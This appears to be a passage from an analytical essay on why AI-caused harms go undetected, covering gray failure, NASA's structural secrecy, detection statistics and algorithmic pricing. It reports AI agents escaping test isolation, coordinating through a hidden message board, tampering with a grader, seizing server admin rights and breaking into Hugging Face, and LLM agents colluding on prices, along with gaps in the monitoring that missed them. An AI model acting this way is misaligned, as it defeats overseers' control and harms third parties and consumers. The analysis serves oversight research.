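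*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, records that the first bug ended on 4 September, 30 days after it began. On 12 September, more than five weeks after that bug appeared, Anthropic announced that it had identified the causes of all the reported problems. It thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find and isolate the bugs. In the gray failure model, the evaluations were the observer, and the users, who had correctly reported a fault, were the applications.

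None of the bugs gave Claude a different aim, so this was malfunction, not misalignment. But many users thought Anthropic was deliberately making the model worse. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, notes that the company answered this accusation directly. A bug, a cost-cutting decision or a model that had learned to put in less effort could each make users complain of worse answers, so the complaint alone cannot identify the cause. Anthropic could identify it because it had access to the servers and could trace the bad answers to particular changes.

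Finding a change that removes the problem does not show whether it was a bug or misalignment, because a single deletion could also stop the mortgage agent from inflating valuations. A better clue is that the stray foreign characters, unlike those valuations, do not favour any particular outcome.

The case involved no misalignment, so it does not show that engineers would mistake misalignment for a bug. Misalignment in the model's weights might be easier to reproduce than these bugs, since it would be present on every server. It could also be harder to notice if the answers looked normal and users had nothing to report.

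A similar episode with more mixed causes followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced new complaints to three changes. The first introduced a bug that kept deleting the record of Claude's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated reviews, and finding its cause took over a week. The second was an instruction to write less, which worsened Claude's programming even though weeks of testing had found no problem. The third deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning so that users would wait less. Anthropic later called this the wrong trade-off and reversed it.

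That last change was closer to misalignment with users, because the product worked as its developer intended but did not do what many users wanted. The changes affected different groups of users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. As in 2025, neither evaluations nor internal use reproduced the problems at first, and Anthropic said that users' reports led it to the problems.

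### Users and neighbouring components as observers

Operators can collect reports from users about faults that monitors miss. In a later talk, also titled *Gray Failure*, Huang and Li (2024) explain that Azure lets customers report problems directly and combines these reports with its own data. They also warn that a monitor watching one cluster of machines can miss a fault that is minor in every cluster but severe across all of them. The mortgage lenders have the same difficulty, since each has only about two extra defaults.

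*Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) presents Panorama, which turns each component into an observer of the others it deals with. Programs already contain code for handling errors, such as retrying a request that got no answer, but this code often does not report the error elsewhere. Panorama finds this code and adds instructions that report the error, the component responsible and what the reporting program was doing. It also collects reports of success. It judges each component by a majority vote across observers, favouring recent reports, so a single faulty observer cannot make a healthy component look failed.

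The researchers reproduced 15 real gray failures in four widely used systems, and Panorama detected every one within 7 seconds. The existing detectors they compared it with caught only one of the 15 within five minutes. In a 25-hour run under normal conditions, Panorama raised false alarms only during the first 22 seconds, while the system was starting up. All 15 failures were known and had caused severe disruption, so the test does not show how many subtler failures Panorama would miss.

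Panorama has trouble when a queue sits between two components. In one failure of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates other programs, the part that processed requests had stopped, but another part could still add requests to the queue. An early version of Panorama counted each addition as a sign of health. The researchers fixed this by treating a queued request as only a provisional sign of health until there was evidence that it had been processed. Majority voting can also fail, as when many observers were overloaded and Panorama wrongly judged a healthy component to be faulty.

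Panorama also assumes that all the components trust each other and belong to one organisation. The mortgage vendor, the data company and the lenders are separate firms, and a firm may not want to report its own faults. Even within one firm, knowledge of a fault can remain scattered. A report that something is wrong also may not show which component is at fault, and finding that component requires separate methods. Huang and colleagues describe a "blame game" in which two teams each think the other's component is at fault.

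### When nobody downstream can recognise a bad answer

Panorama depends on errors that other programs can recognise, such as a request that times out. An inflated house valuation causes no such error. The mortgage agent returns a plausible figure on time, the lender's software accepts it and the borrower gets the loan. Every application works normally and the observer reports no fault, so the agent falls into the same cell of the table as a healthy system. Its inflated valuations become a gray failure only years later, if lenders notice the missed payments while the vendor's checks still pass.

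Relying on complaints could even make this tilt worse. Applicants whom the agent wrongly refuses have a reason to complain, but those it wrongly approves usually don't, so a vendor that adjusted its agent in response to complaints would push it further towards approval. OpenAI ran a similar risk when it used thumbs-up ratings from users in training its flattering update to GPT-4o.

Hardware faults are easier to check because a second calculation can serve as a reference. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built Orthrus, a tool that repeats selected calculations on other cores and compares the results. It caught 87% of deliberately introduced errors with one core set aside for checking, and 96% with four. Repeating a calculation works because a healthy core gives the right answer. A second run of the mortgage agent would repeat the inflated valuation, so the lender would have to pay for human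 appraisals before seeing any sign of a fault.

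## Structural secrecy, in which no one holds enough of the facts

An organisation can have every fact that would reveal a fault and still fail to recognise it, because no one person has enough of the facts. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) calls this structural secrecy. Her main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan argues that NASA's structure affected how information travelled and how people interpreted it, which hid the seriousness of a known problem without anyone intending to hide it. Structural secrecy can occur even when everyone has seen the same damage, unlike gray failure, which requires two observers to see different things in the same component.

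The problem was in the shuttle's booster rockets. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints. Shuttles had been coming back with damaged O-rings since 1981. On the cold morning of the Challenger launch, the rings failed to seal, and hot gas burned through a joint. The people who worked on the boosters knew about the earlier damage but believed it was safe to fly, and those who might have corrected them relied on their judgement.

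### Specialisation, summaries and reporting rules

Specialisation contributes to structural secrecy because it makes people depend on experts whose work they cannot check. NASA had several safety organisations, and independent outside regulators also oversaw the shuttle. But the regulators inspected only occasionally, and a problem reached them only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious. If the engineers mistook a serious problem for a minor one, the regulators would probably never hear of it.

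Summaries tend to lose doubt as they move up an organization. Before each launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review with four levels. At the lowest level, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the charts had shrunk to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes, and the contradictory data had disappeared. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, adds that engineers fixed the problems they found at each level before moving to the next, so the data supporting a launch grew along the way. NASA had designed the review to be adversarial, but in practice it confirmed the engineers' original assessment.

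The same could happen in the mortgage example. Suppose the agent values a house at somewhere between $280,000 and $340,000. The loan officer's screen shows $310,000, and the monthly report to the lender's board shows only the average valuation. All of these figures are correct, but the board cannot tell how unsure the agent was.

Reporting rules determine which observations count as signals. NASA sorted shuttle parts by what would happen if they failed, and more than 700 parts were in the same category as the boosters. In 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned in a memo of a "catastrophe" if nobody fixed the joints. According to Vaughan, people at NASA read this as a routine statement of the part's official category, though outsiders later saw it as a desperate alarm. The rules also required numerical evidence for launch decisions, so a hunch that would have been welcome in the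 laboratory had little influence on those decisions.

Even a well-kept record can fail to connect related facts. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA's list of critical parts for the orbiter, which carries the crew, had complete cross-references to the test requirements. The entry for the booster joint had none, which made it harder to track whether the tests matched the danger.

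### How it differs from a cover-up and from normalization of deviance

Structural secrecy can occur even when everyone passes on exactly what the rules require. Unlike a cover-up, it doesn't depend on someone knowing that a problem is serious and keeping others from finding out. If NASA's top officials had asked the booster engineers in 1984 whether the O-rings were safe, an honest engineer would have called them an acceptable risk.

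Structural secrecy is also distinct from normalization of deviance, Vaughan's better-known term for how people come to accept something they first saw as a warning. After a flight with damaged O-rings, the engineers would identify the damage as a possible danger, analyse it and reclassify it as acceptable. Each successful flight then became a precedent for the next. People who knew about the damage were not alarmed because they had come to see it as normal, while structural secrecy explains why nobody else stepped in.

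The warnings were also less clear than they seem in hindsight. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, calls them mixed, weak and routine. They were mixed because engineers often fixed a problem and then saw several flights without damage. A launch in January 1985, after three nights at around 20°F, had the worst damage yet, but this was a weak signal because the engineers thought such cold was unlikely to return. The warnings had become routine by the middle of that year, when the O-rings were eroding on every flight. The engineers took this as evidence that they understood the joint, since they had predicted the erosion and believed a second ring would hold if the first failed.

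### The night before the launch

The evening before the launch, 34 people discussed the forecast, which was colder than for any previous launch, by teleconference. They were at Thiokol in Utah, at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, and at the launch site in Florida. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting.

They had prepared in a hurry, because a decision before 12:30 a.m. would avoid the cost of fuelling the shuttle and then draining it. They divided up the charts, and some wrote the final recommendation without seeing the data that others were still preparing. The recommendation was not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. But other charts included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F and had given trouble at 75°F. Marshall's managers angrily attacked these inconsistencies.

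Thiokol's staff then left the line to confer. Four of its managers, without the engineers, reversed the recommendation. They returned to say that Thiokol had re-examined its data and now favoured launching, but did not mention that the engineers still objected. When Marshall's managers asked whether anyone had anything more to say, nobody spoke. People at the other sites did not know about the continuing objections, and the engineers did not know that many people elsewhere had expected a cancellation or that Marshall's top decision maker had been listing whom to call to stop the launch.

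Rank helped to keep people quiet. One engineer later expressed regret to investigators for not doing more to stop the launch, but added, "I'm not of that grade structure". Neither NASA nor Thiokol brought all the participants together afterwards to compare what they knew. Many of them learned what had happened at the other sites only years later, when Vaughan sent them a draft of her book.

The silence at the end of the call is hard to classify using the truthful-components test. A frank answer from any of Thiokol's engineers would have revealed the disagreement, so the difficulty was not purely structural. But the engineers were hardly concealing their views, since they had argued their case openly an hour or so earlier and saw the decision as their managers' to make. Asking named people for their views can reduce this kind of silence, but it would not have helped with the doubts that the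 readiness reviews had removed over the years.

### Mistake or misconduct

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the people who made the launch decision did not know the recent history of the O-rings, Thiokol's original written advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. Vaughan agrees that the participants lacked important facts but disagrees with the commission about why. In Vaughan's summary, the commission believed that middle managers at Marshall had suppressed information and broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

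Vaughan started from the same belief, because she was looking for a case of misconduct to study. She examined the three most controversial alleged rule violations and found that all three actions had complied with NASA's rules. For example, commission members were angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint on the boosters, because they thought this meant ignoring an order not to fly. At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review before launch, and a waiver was a signed document permitting an exception after that review. The commission also reported that a 1977 memo by a NASA technician had called the joint's design unacceptable. The memo actually stated that making "no change" was unacceptable and listed ways to improve the design.

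Vaughan traces these errors to structural secrecy within the commission. The president had given it three months, so it relied on government investigators, who conducted 160 interviews and briefed its members on what mattered. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the teleconference, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. This made the disagreement look like one between managers and engineers, although some engineers had favoured the launch.

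The evidence about the rules strongly supports Vaughan, because anyone can check it against NASA's documents. But it does not show that the managers behaved well. A manager can follow every rule and still bully people, and Vaughan herself writes that Marshall's managers intimidated the engineers. Most of the participants accepted her account when they read the draft, which is not surprising, since it is easier to accept that you made a mistake than that you committed misconduct.

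### Columbia, and the charge that managers get off lightly

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Foam had hit shuttles before, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that NASA had tolerated the foam without sufficient engineering justification, and that the silence of its safety processes had undermined oversight.

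While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked several times for satellite photographs of the wing. According to Vaughan, the mission manager refused some requests because they had not come through the required reporting hierarchy. The manager dismissed others on the grounds that photographs would take time and delay the next launch, and that nothing could be done about any damage. The reporting rules thus gave the manager a reason to disregard a request without judging whether it was sensible.

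The official inquiry concluded that NASA had not fixed the causes of the Challenger accident. Vaughan had predicted in 1996 that the system would produce another accident, which counts in favour of her theory, although she did not predict when or how. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that Vaughan took part in the inquiry, so its agreement with her is weaker support than it looks.

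One objection to this account is that it excuses the managers. If NASA's structure produced both accidents, no individual seems to be at fault. Boisjoly, who had opposed the Challenger launch more vigorously than anyone, complained to Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." The account also seems to deny credit to the engineers who resisted the pressure that managers gave in to.

Vaughan replies that the usual approach lets top administrators escape blame. The public investigation of Challenger focused on middle managers at Marshall and paid little attention to the top administrators who had promised Congress an unachievable number of launches. Replacing the middle managers would also leave their successors under the same pressures. This is a good argument for looking beyond the middle managers, but it does not clear them. Someone who never received a warning is less to blame than someone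 who received it and declined to look, as Columbia's mission manager did.

### Who knew what at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Instead, they cooperated and tried to cheat. OpenAI's technical report on the incident calls this behaviour misaligned, and the dates in the report show that the company failed to recognise the behaviour for weeks.

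In May, during earlier training runs, agents had begun leaving each other notes on an internal server. Late that month, an OpenAI team saw an agent using both this improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, where they found agents using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

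Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the server fail. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they had found. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the server had cleared the message board only as a side effect. The agents had a new one by the next day.

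OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, apparently without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents again, at first without suspecting a connection to the intrusion. The following day its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion, and its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents had kept the files.

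OpenAI's question on 17 July appears to have been sincere. If Hugging Face had asked in return whether OpenAI's agents were responsible, an honest employee would have said there was no sign of it. This part of the delay was therefore structural by the truthful-components test. The companies found the connection within a day of comparing specific credentials.

The earlier delay had several causes. The team in May and the responders in June knew about a message board, but the leaders in July did not. On 27 June, people who knew about the board decided to let the test continue. The agents also often wrote down their reasoning, but some of this evidence went unread because OpenAI had focused its monitoring of such reasoning on agents used for programming, not on research runs like these. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the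 break-in.

The agents' attempts to hide their cheating seem to have contributed little. They tried to erase or alter signs of it, but their target was the automated grader. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, and none of the tampering it saw had changed the logs that its monitors read. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also found only small-scale tampering, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Its scope did not include OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of who knew what rests on the company's word.

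Reporting categories probably mattered here, as they had at NASA. An outage with stolen administrator rights looks like a security incident, so the responders closed the security holes, as security teams do. They could do this without asking why agents on separate tasks were helping each other. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories, and plans to escalate cases of unauthorised cooperation between agents.

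This case is stronger evidence about illegible misalignment than the bugs in Claude, because the agents were misaligned and OpenAI at first treated the symptoms as a security problem. It also weakens the assumption that a firm will bring the facts together if it owns every component and keeps good records. OpenAI ran the agents, the tests and the server, and had the logs, yet the facts stayed scattered. However, the message board's importance is easier to see now than it was in June, and the leaders might not have kept the tests closed even if they had known about the board.

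### Groups of agents that do not pool their facts

AI agents can also fail to combine what they know, even in a small group with no ranks or reporting rules. Suppose four agents are choosing between two houses. All of them know the same two advantages of the first house, and each knows one advantage of the second house that the others do not. If every advantage counts equally, each agent prefers the first house, because it knows two advantages of that house and only one of the second. Together, they know four advantages of the second house, which makes it the better choice.

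Anthropic tested groups of four agents on problems of this kind, which researchers call hidden-profile tasks. The agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted between two options. In 400 episodes per model, the right option won a majority about 85% of the time with Mythos 5, but only 17–36% of the time with the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the right option at least three votes about 31% of the time, so most of the models gained little or nothing from their discussions.

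Anthropic notes that human groups have a similar weakness. People tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and those with unshared facts either never mention them or do not press them once a consensus has formed. The experiment probably exaggerates how often neglecting unshared facts leads to a bad decision, because Anthropic chose problems in which the shared facts favored the wrong answer. A group can still decide well without the unshared facts if the shared ones support the right choice.

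Telling agents to listen more to a lone dissenter would help them pool their knowledge, but it would also make them easier to fool. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

If one agent has all the facts, the group doesn't need to pool them. But someone has to collect them first, which is harder when the facts belong to separate firms, as in the mortgage example.

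## Telling an AI-caused effect from ordinary variation

Suppose an investigator gets the records of every lender in the mortgage example. The investigator finds 105,000 defaults among a million loans, but can't tell from the files that 100,000 of them would have happened without the agent's tilt towards approval. The investigator has to estimate that number from the background variation in defaults. The difficulty of doing so depends less on the number of loans than on what the investigator can compare them with.

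### Why noise cancels and a shared tilt does not

An agent's errors can vary randomly from case to case, or they can share a bias in one direction. Random errors partly cancel over many cases, as when an agent overvalues some houses and undervalues others, but the total effect of a shared bias grows in proportion to the number of cases.

The same arithmetic applies to defaults. If a loan has a 10% chance of default, the standard deviation of the outcome, σ, is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. Among *N* independent loans, the number of defaults typically differs from the expected number by about √*N* × σ. A tilt that raises each loan's chance of default by δ adds *N*δ defaults on average. In the mortgage example, δ is 0.005, or half a percentage point.

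| Number of loans | Extra defaults from the tilt | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 300 |

A lender with 400 loans cannot detect the tilt, but across a million loans the tilt is about 17 times as large as the random variation.

The copies of the agent share the tilt because they share a model and a scaffold. Human appraisers have biases too, but some are generous and others strict, so part of their bias cancels. (They can still share a tilt, for example if they all depend on lenders for work.)

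Hiring several vendors would help less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which found that two wrong models often give the same wrong answer, also simulated a job market. Each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since a weak applicant should do badly everywhere, but 20 firms with different models are still far from 20 independent judges.

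### Why a million loans may not be enough

The best way to measure the tilt would be a randomised comparison, in which a coin toss decides whether the agent or a human underwriter handles each application. With *n* loans in each group, the usual test statistic is expected to be

*t* = √(*n*/2) × δ/σ.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the tilt, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the investigator needs an expected *t* of about 2.8. Solving for *n* gives a common rule of thumb:

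*n* ≈ 16σ²/δ².

With σ = 0.3 and δ = 0.005, this comes to 57,600 loans per group. A market with a million loans could easily supply them.

But suppose nobody ran such a comparison, and the investigator has only the monthly national default rate from before and after the lenders adopted the agent. Interest rates, unemployment and house prices move this rate up and down, typically by one percentage point. By the same rule, applied to months instead of loans with σ = 1 percentage point and δ = 0.5, the investigator needs 16 × 1²/0.5² = 64 months of data before the change and 64 after it. That is more than ten years, and the vendor would probably have replaced the agent several times by then.

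Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the months are independent, and bad months tend to follow one another. If half of each month's deviation from normal carried over into the next, the investigator would need about three times as many months, or 16 years on each side.

More loans would hardly help. If τ is the standard deviation of the shocks that hit all loans together, the variance of the monthly default rate is

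τ² + σ²/*N*.

The second term shrinks as *N* grows, but the first does not, so τ² is a floor. With a million loans, chance differences between borrowers move the rate by only about 0.03 percentage points, while the common shocks still move it by 1 point. A correlation of only about 0.001 between the outcomes of any two loans is enough to produce such a floor.

A randomised comparison avoids the floor because a recession affects both groups, so its effect cancels out when the investigator subtracts one default rate from the other. An investigator with only national figures has no second group to compare. The 5,000 extra defaults are far more than chance would produce, but they move the rate only half as much as it changes in an ordinary month, and nobody knows what the rate would otherwise have been.

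### Small effects in noisy sales

Advertisers have tried hard to solve a similar problem. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 large field experiments with US retailers and brokerages, covering $2.8 million of digital advertising. Most reached millions of customers. Yet the median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide, so an advertiser often could not distinguish a disastrous campaign from an excellent one.

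Advertising's effect is hard to measure because individual purchases vary enormously. An earlier version of the paper, Lewis and Rao (2013), *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, works through a typical retail campaign. Customers spend $7 on average over the two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75, and the campaign has to raise this average by only $0.35 to earn a 25% return. With a million people in each group, the retailer would very probably find that the campaign had some effect. With 100,000 in each, it would miss the effect 74% of the time. Only three of the 25 experiments were large enough to reliably tell a 50% return from breaking even.

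Without random assignment the problem is far worse, because advertisers choose whom to target. In one of the paper's examples, an ad breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the people who see it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who don't, that difference is 600 times the effect of the ad. The mortgage investigator could similarly mistake a difference between borrowers for an effect of the agent by comparing lenders that use it with lenders that don't. If the adopters already attracted riskier borrowers, with a default rate one percentage point higher, that difference would be twice the size of the tilt.

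Relative to the noise, the tilt in the mortgage example is about three and a half times as large as the effect of the typical advertising campaign, so a randomised test would need only about one-thirteenth as many cases. But a lender has to wait years for defaults, while a retailer can count its sales within weeks.

Lewis and Rao also found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spent vastly different amounts on advertising. They argue that when information is this scarce, firms face little pressure to settle on the right amount. This makes it less likely that a lender with a sounder agent will soon undercut its rivals. If ordinary luck changes lenders' losses more than the tilt does, competition will be slow to reward the better lender, and other lenders will be slow to learn why it is doing better.

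### How much of a model's error is systematic

A shared tilt would matter less if AI systems mostly failed at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

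Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested four models or model families from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3) on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Errors were more incoherent on tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because hard tasks might produce scattered errors anyway, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The long attempts were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the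 hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

An online critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, offers another explanation for the difference between long and short attempts. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can make a case for more. Longer reasoning would then produce more scattered answers because of the questions, regardless of the model. A second critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that a high share of variance is little evidence of whether a model coherently pursues goals contrary to people's interests, and that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors,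 replied that a schemer would show up as bias because it would consistently achieve an outcome that nobody wanted.

For the mortgage agent, a bigger problem with the measure is that it describes single cases, while a tilt does its damage over many. Suppose the agent's valuations of any given house have a standard deviation of $20,000 from run to run and average $2,000 too high. Variance makes up 99% of the error on that house, so the agent looks like a hot mess. Over 1,000 houses, however, the standard deviation of the average error falls to about $630 while the tilt stays at $2,000, so variance makes up only 9% of the error in the average.

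In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a science test and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but bias did not change.

The paper does not directly estimate shared tilt, because it measures bias on each question separately. An agent that always overvalued one house and always undervalued the next would count as heavily biased, though its errors would cancel out over the whole market. The researchers also believe that their tasks involved no meaningful error in the training objective. They worry that bias will come to dominate as models improve if the objective is wrong. The mortgage agent's objective may have been wrong, since it learned from old files that may have contained too few refusals. The results are therefore poor evidence that its errors would be mostly random.

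### Algorithms that keep prices high

An AI's effect on prices is hard to identify because prices rise for many innocent reasons. Software that keeps prices above the competitive level is misaligned with the public's interest, but it may be doing what its deployer wants. Unlike the mortgage lenders, a shop that earns more than expected has little reason to look for a fault.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn to collude by trial and error. In the basic experiment, two simulated firms each used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated profits for each price in each situation and updates it with experience. The programs chose among 15 prices and stored only the last price each firm had set. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. Their average profits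 were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on how they learned.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a program might have failed to find a better price. But these programs punished rivals for cutting prices. When one did, the other responded with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to the old level. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, which made punishment impossible, most of the extra profit disappeared. Other economists dispute how far such results reflect real coordination. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews studies in which prices looked collusive because the programs had explored too little.

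When pricing algorithms collude, they can punish each other with price cuts that look like ordinary market movements. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, Q-learning programs started price wars both when a rival cut its price and when demand fell. An outsider who saw prices drop after demand fell would find nothing odd, since prices in a competitive market often do the same.

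Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle down at typical settings. Language models do not need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, in 21 runs with each of two prompts. Both prompts asked for long-run profit without mentioning collusion. The first prompt added that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second that lower prices typically sell more. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts but higher with the first, and profits came close to a monopolist's. In a 2026 revision, the researchers report that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

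The researchers found one contributing cause in the agents' written plans, a wish to avoid price wars. When they reset a run and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices, by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars, so an auditor who read a small sample would probably have missed them. Asking the model would not have helped either, because ChatGPT said no when the researchers asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers.

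Anthropic ran a similar game with three to eight agents that all paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. An investigator could easily have identified the collusion from those messages. When Anthropic removed the direct channels, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence because competing sellers with identical costs may also end up charging the same price. Anthropic does not report how far the matched prices were above cost.

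Markets with several different models can be even harder to interpret. Lee put cheap models from four companies into simulated markets with four sellers each. In all-Claude markets, sellers earned 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 72% in all-Gemini markets and 24% in all-DeepSeek markets. Sellers in all-GPT markets earned none of it, because they raised prices above even the monopoly level and drove customers away. A regulator who looked only at profits would therefore have cleared the GPT sellers.

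Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. In the mixed groups, Gemini opened with the highest prices and settled highest, but DeepSeek, which undercut it slightly, earned the most. An investigator who assumed that the top earner had caused the high prices would have blamed DeepSeek instead of Gemini. These were all small models with their reasoning set to the minimum, so stronger ones may behave differently.

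### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public authority in real time. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. But they did not know which stations had adopted the software, because firms rarely disclose this.

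The researchers had to infer from the prices which stations had adopted the software. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary with the same main title. The team measured how often each station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, how it responded to changes in oil prices, and how it responded to changes in local weather. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

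Adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In places with only two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, and did not rise if only some did. Margins also did not rise at stations without a local competitor.

The figures changed between versions of the paper. In the January 2021 draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three markers to identify adopters, counted about 30% of stations as adopters, and estimated an average rise of 9%. For places with two stations that both adopted, they estimated a rise of 38%, compared with 28% in Assad's working paper at Queen's University. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on how the researchers identified adopters, though the pattern was the same each time.

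Margins could rise for reasons other than collusion. For example, stations might buy software when their business is already changing, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A decision at headquarters should not depend on conditions at one station. The results would still be misleading if a brand changed other policies when it adopted the software.

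Better demand forecasting and closer tracking of wholesale prices are unlikely explanations for the higher margins, because stations without competitors would also have benefited from them, yet those stations gained nothing. The timing is also consistent with learned collusion. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, and the programs could have learned by then that price cuts are unprofitable.

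It is harder to rule out that the programs were making correlated mistakes, a possibility the draft also mentions. If two programs each misjudge how their sales depend on price, and both learn from the same market, they might gradually raise prices together without any strategy. That too might happen only where all the stations had adopted the software. Stations in the study became quicker to follow a rival's price cut but no quicker to follow a rise. This fits a strategy of punishing price cuts, but also a simple rule to match the cheapest competitor. The study is therefore good evidence that the software raised prices by weakening competition, but weaker evidence about what the programs had learned.

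The source of the software matters too. According to Harrington (2024), stations across Germany widely adopted products from one vendor, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software because nobody knows whether the rise came from competitors using the same program or different ones.

### When the effect can be detected

The petrol study also gives reason for more hope, because outsiders found a large effect without any help from the stations or the vendor. They used screening, which means searching market data for patterns that a suspected cause would leave. A regulator with better records should be able to do more with the same method. Clark and Ershov also suggest that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, which would expose a program that punishes every price cut.

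With records of who adopted the software, and when, investigators would not have to guess which firms use it. These records are especially useful if firms adopt at different times. In the mortgage example, the investigator could compare lenders that already use the agent with those that will start next year, and a rise in interest rates would affect both groups. This comparison is impossible if every lender adopts the agent in the same month. Each lender also has good and bad years of its own, so the sample size that matters is the number of lenders. If these swings are typically one percentage point, the investigator needs 64 lenders in each group by the rule of thumb, however many loans each lender has made.

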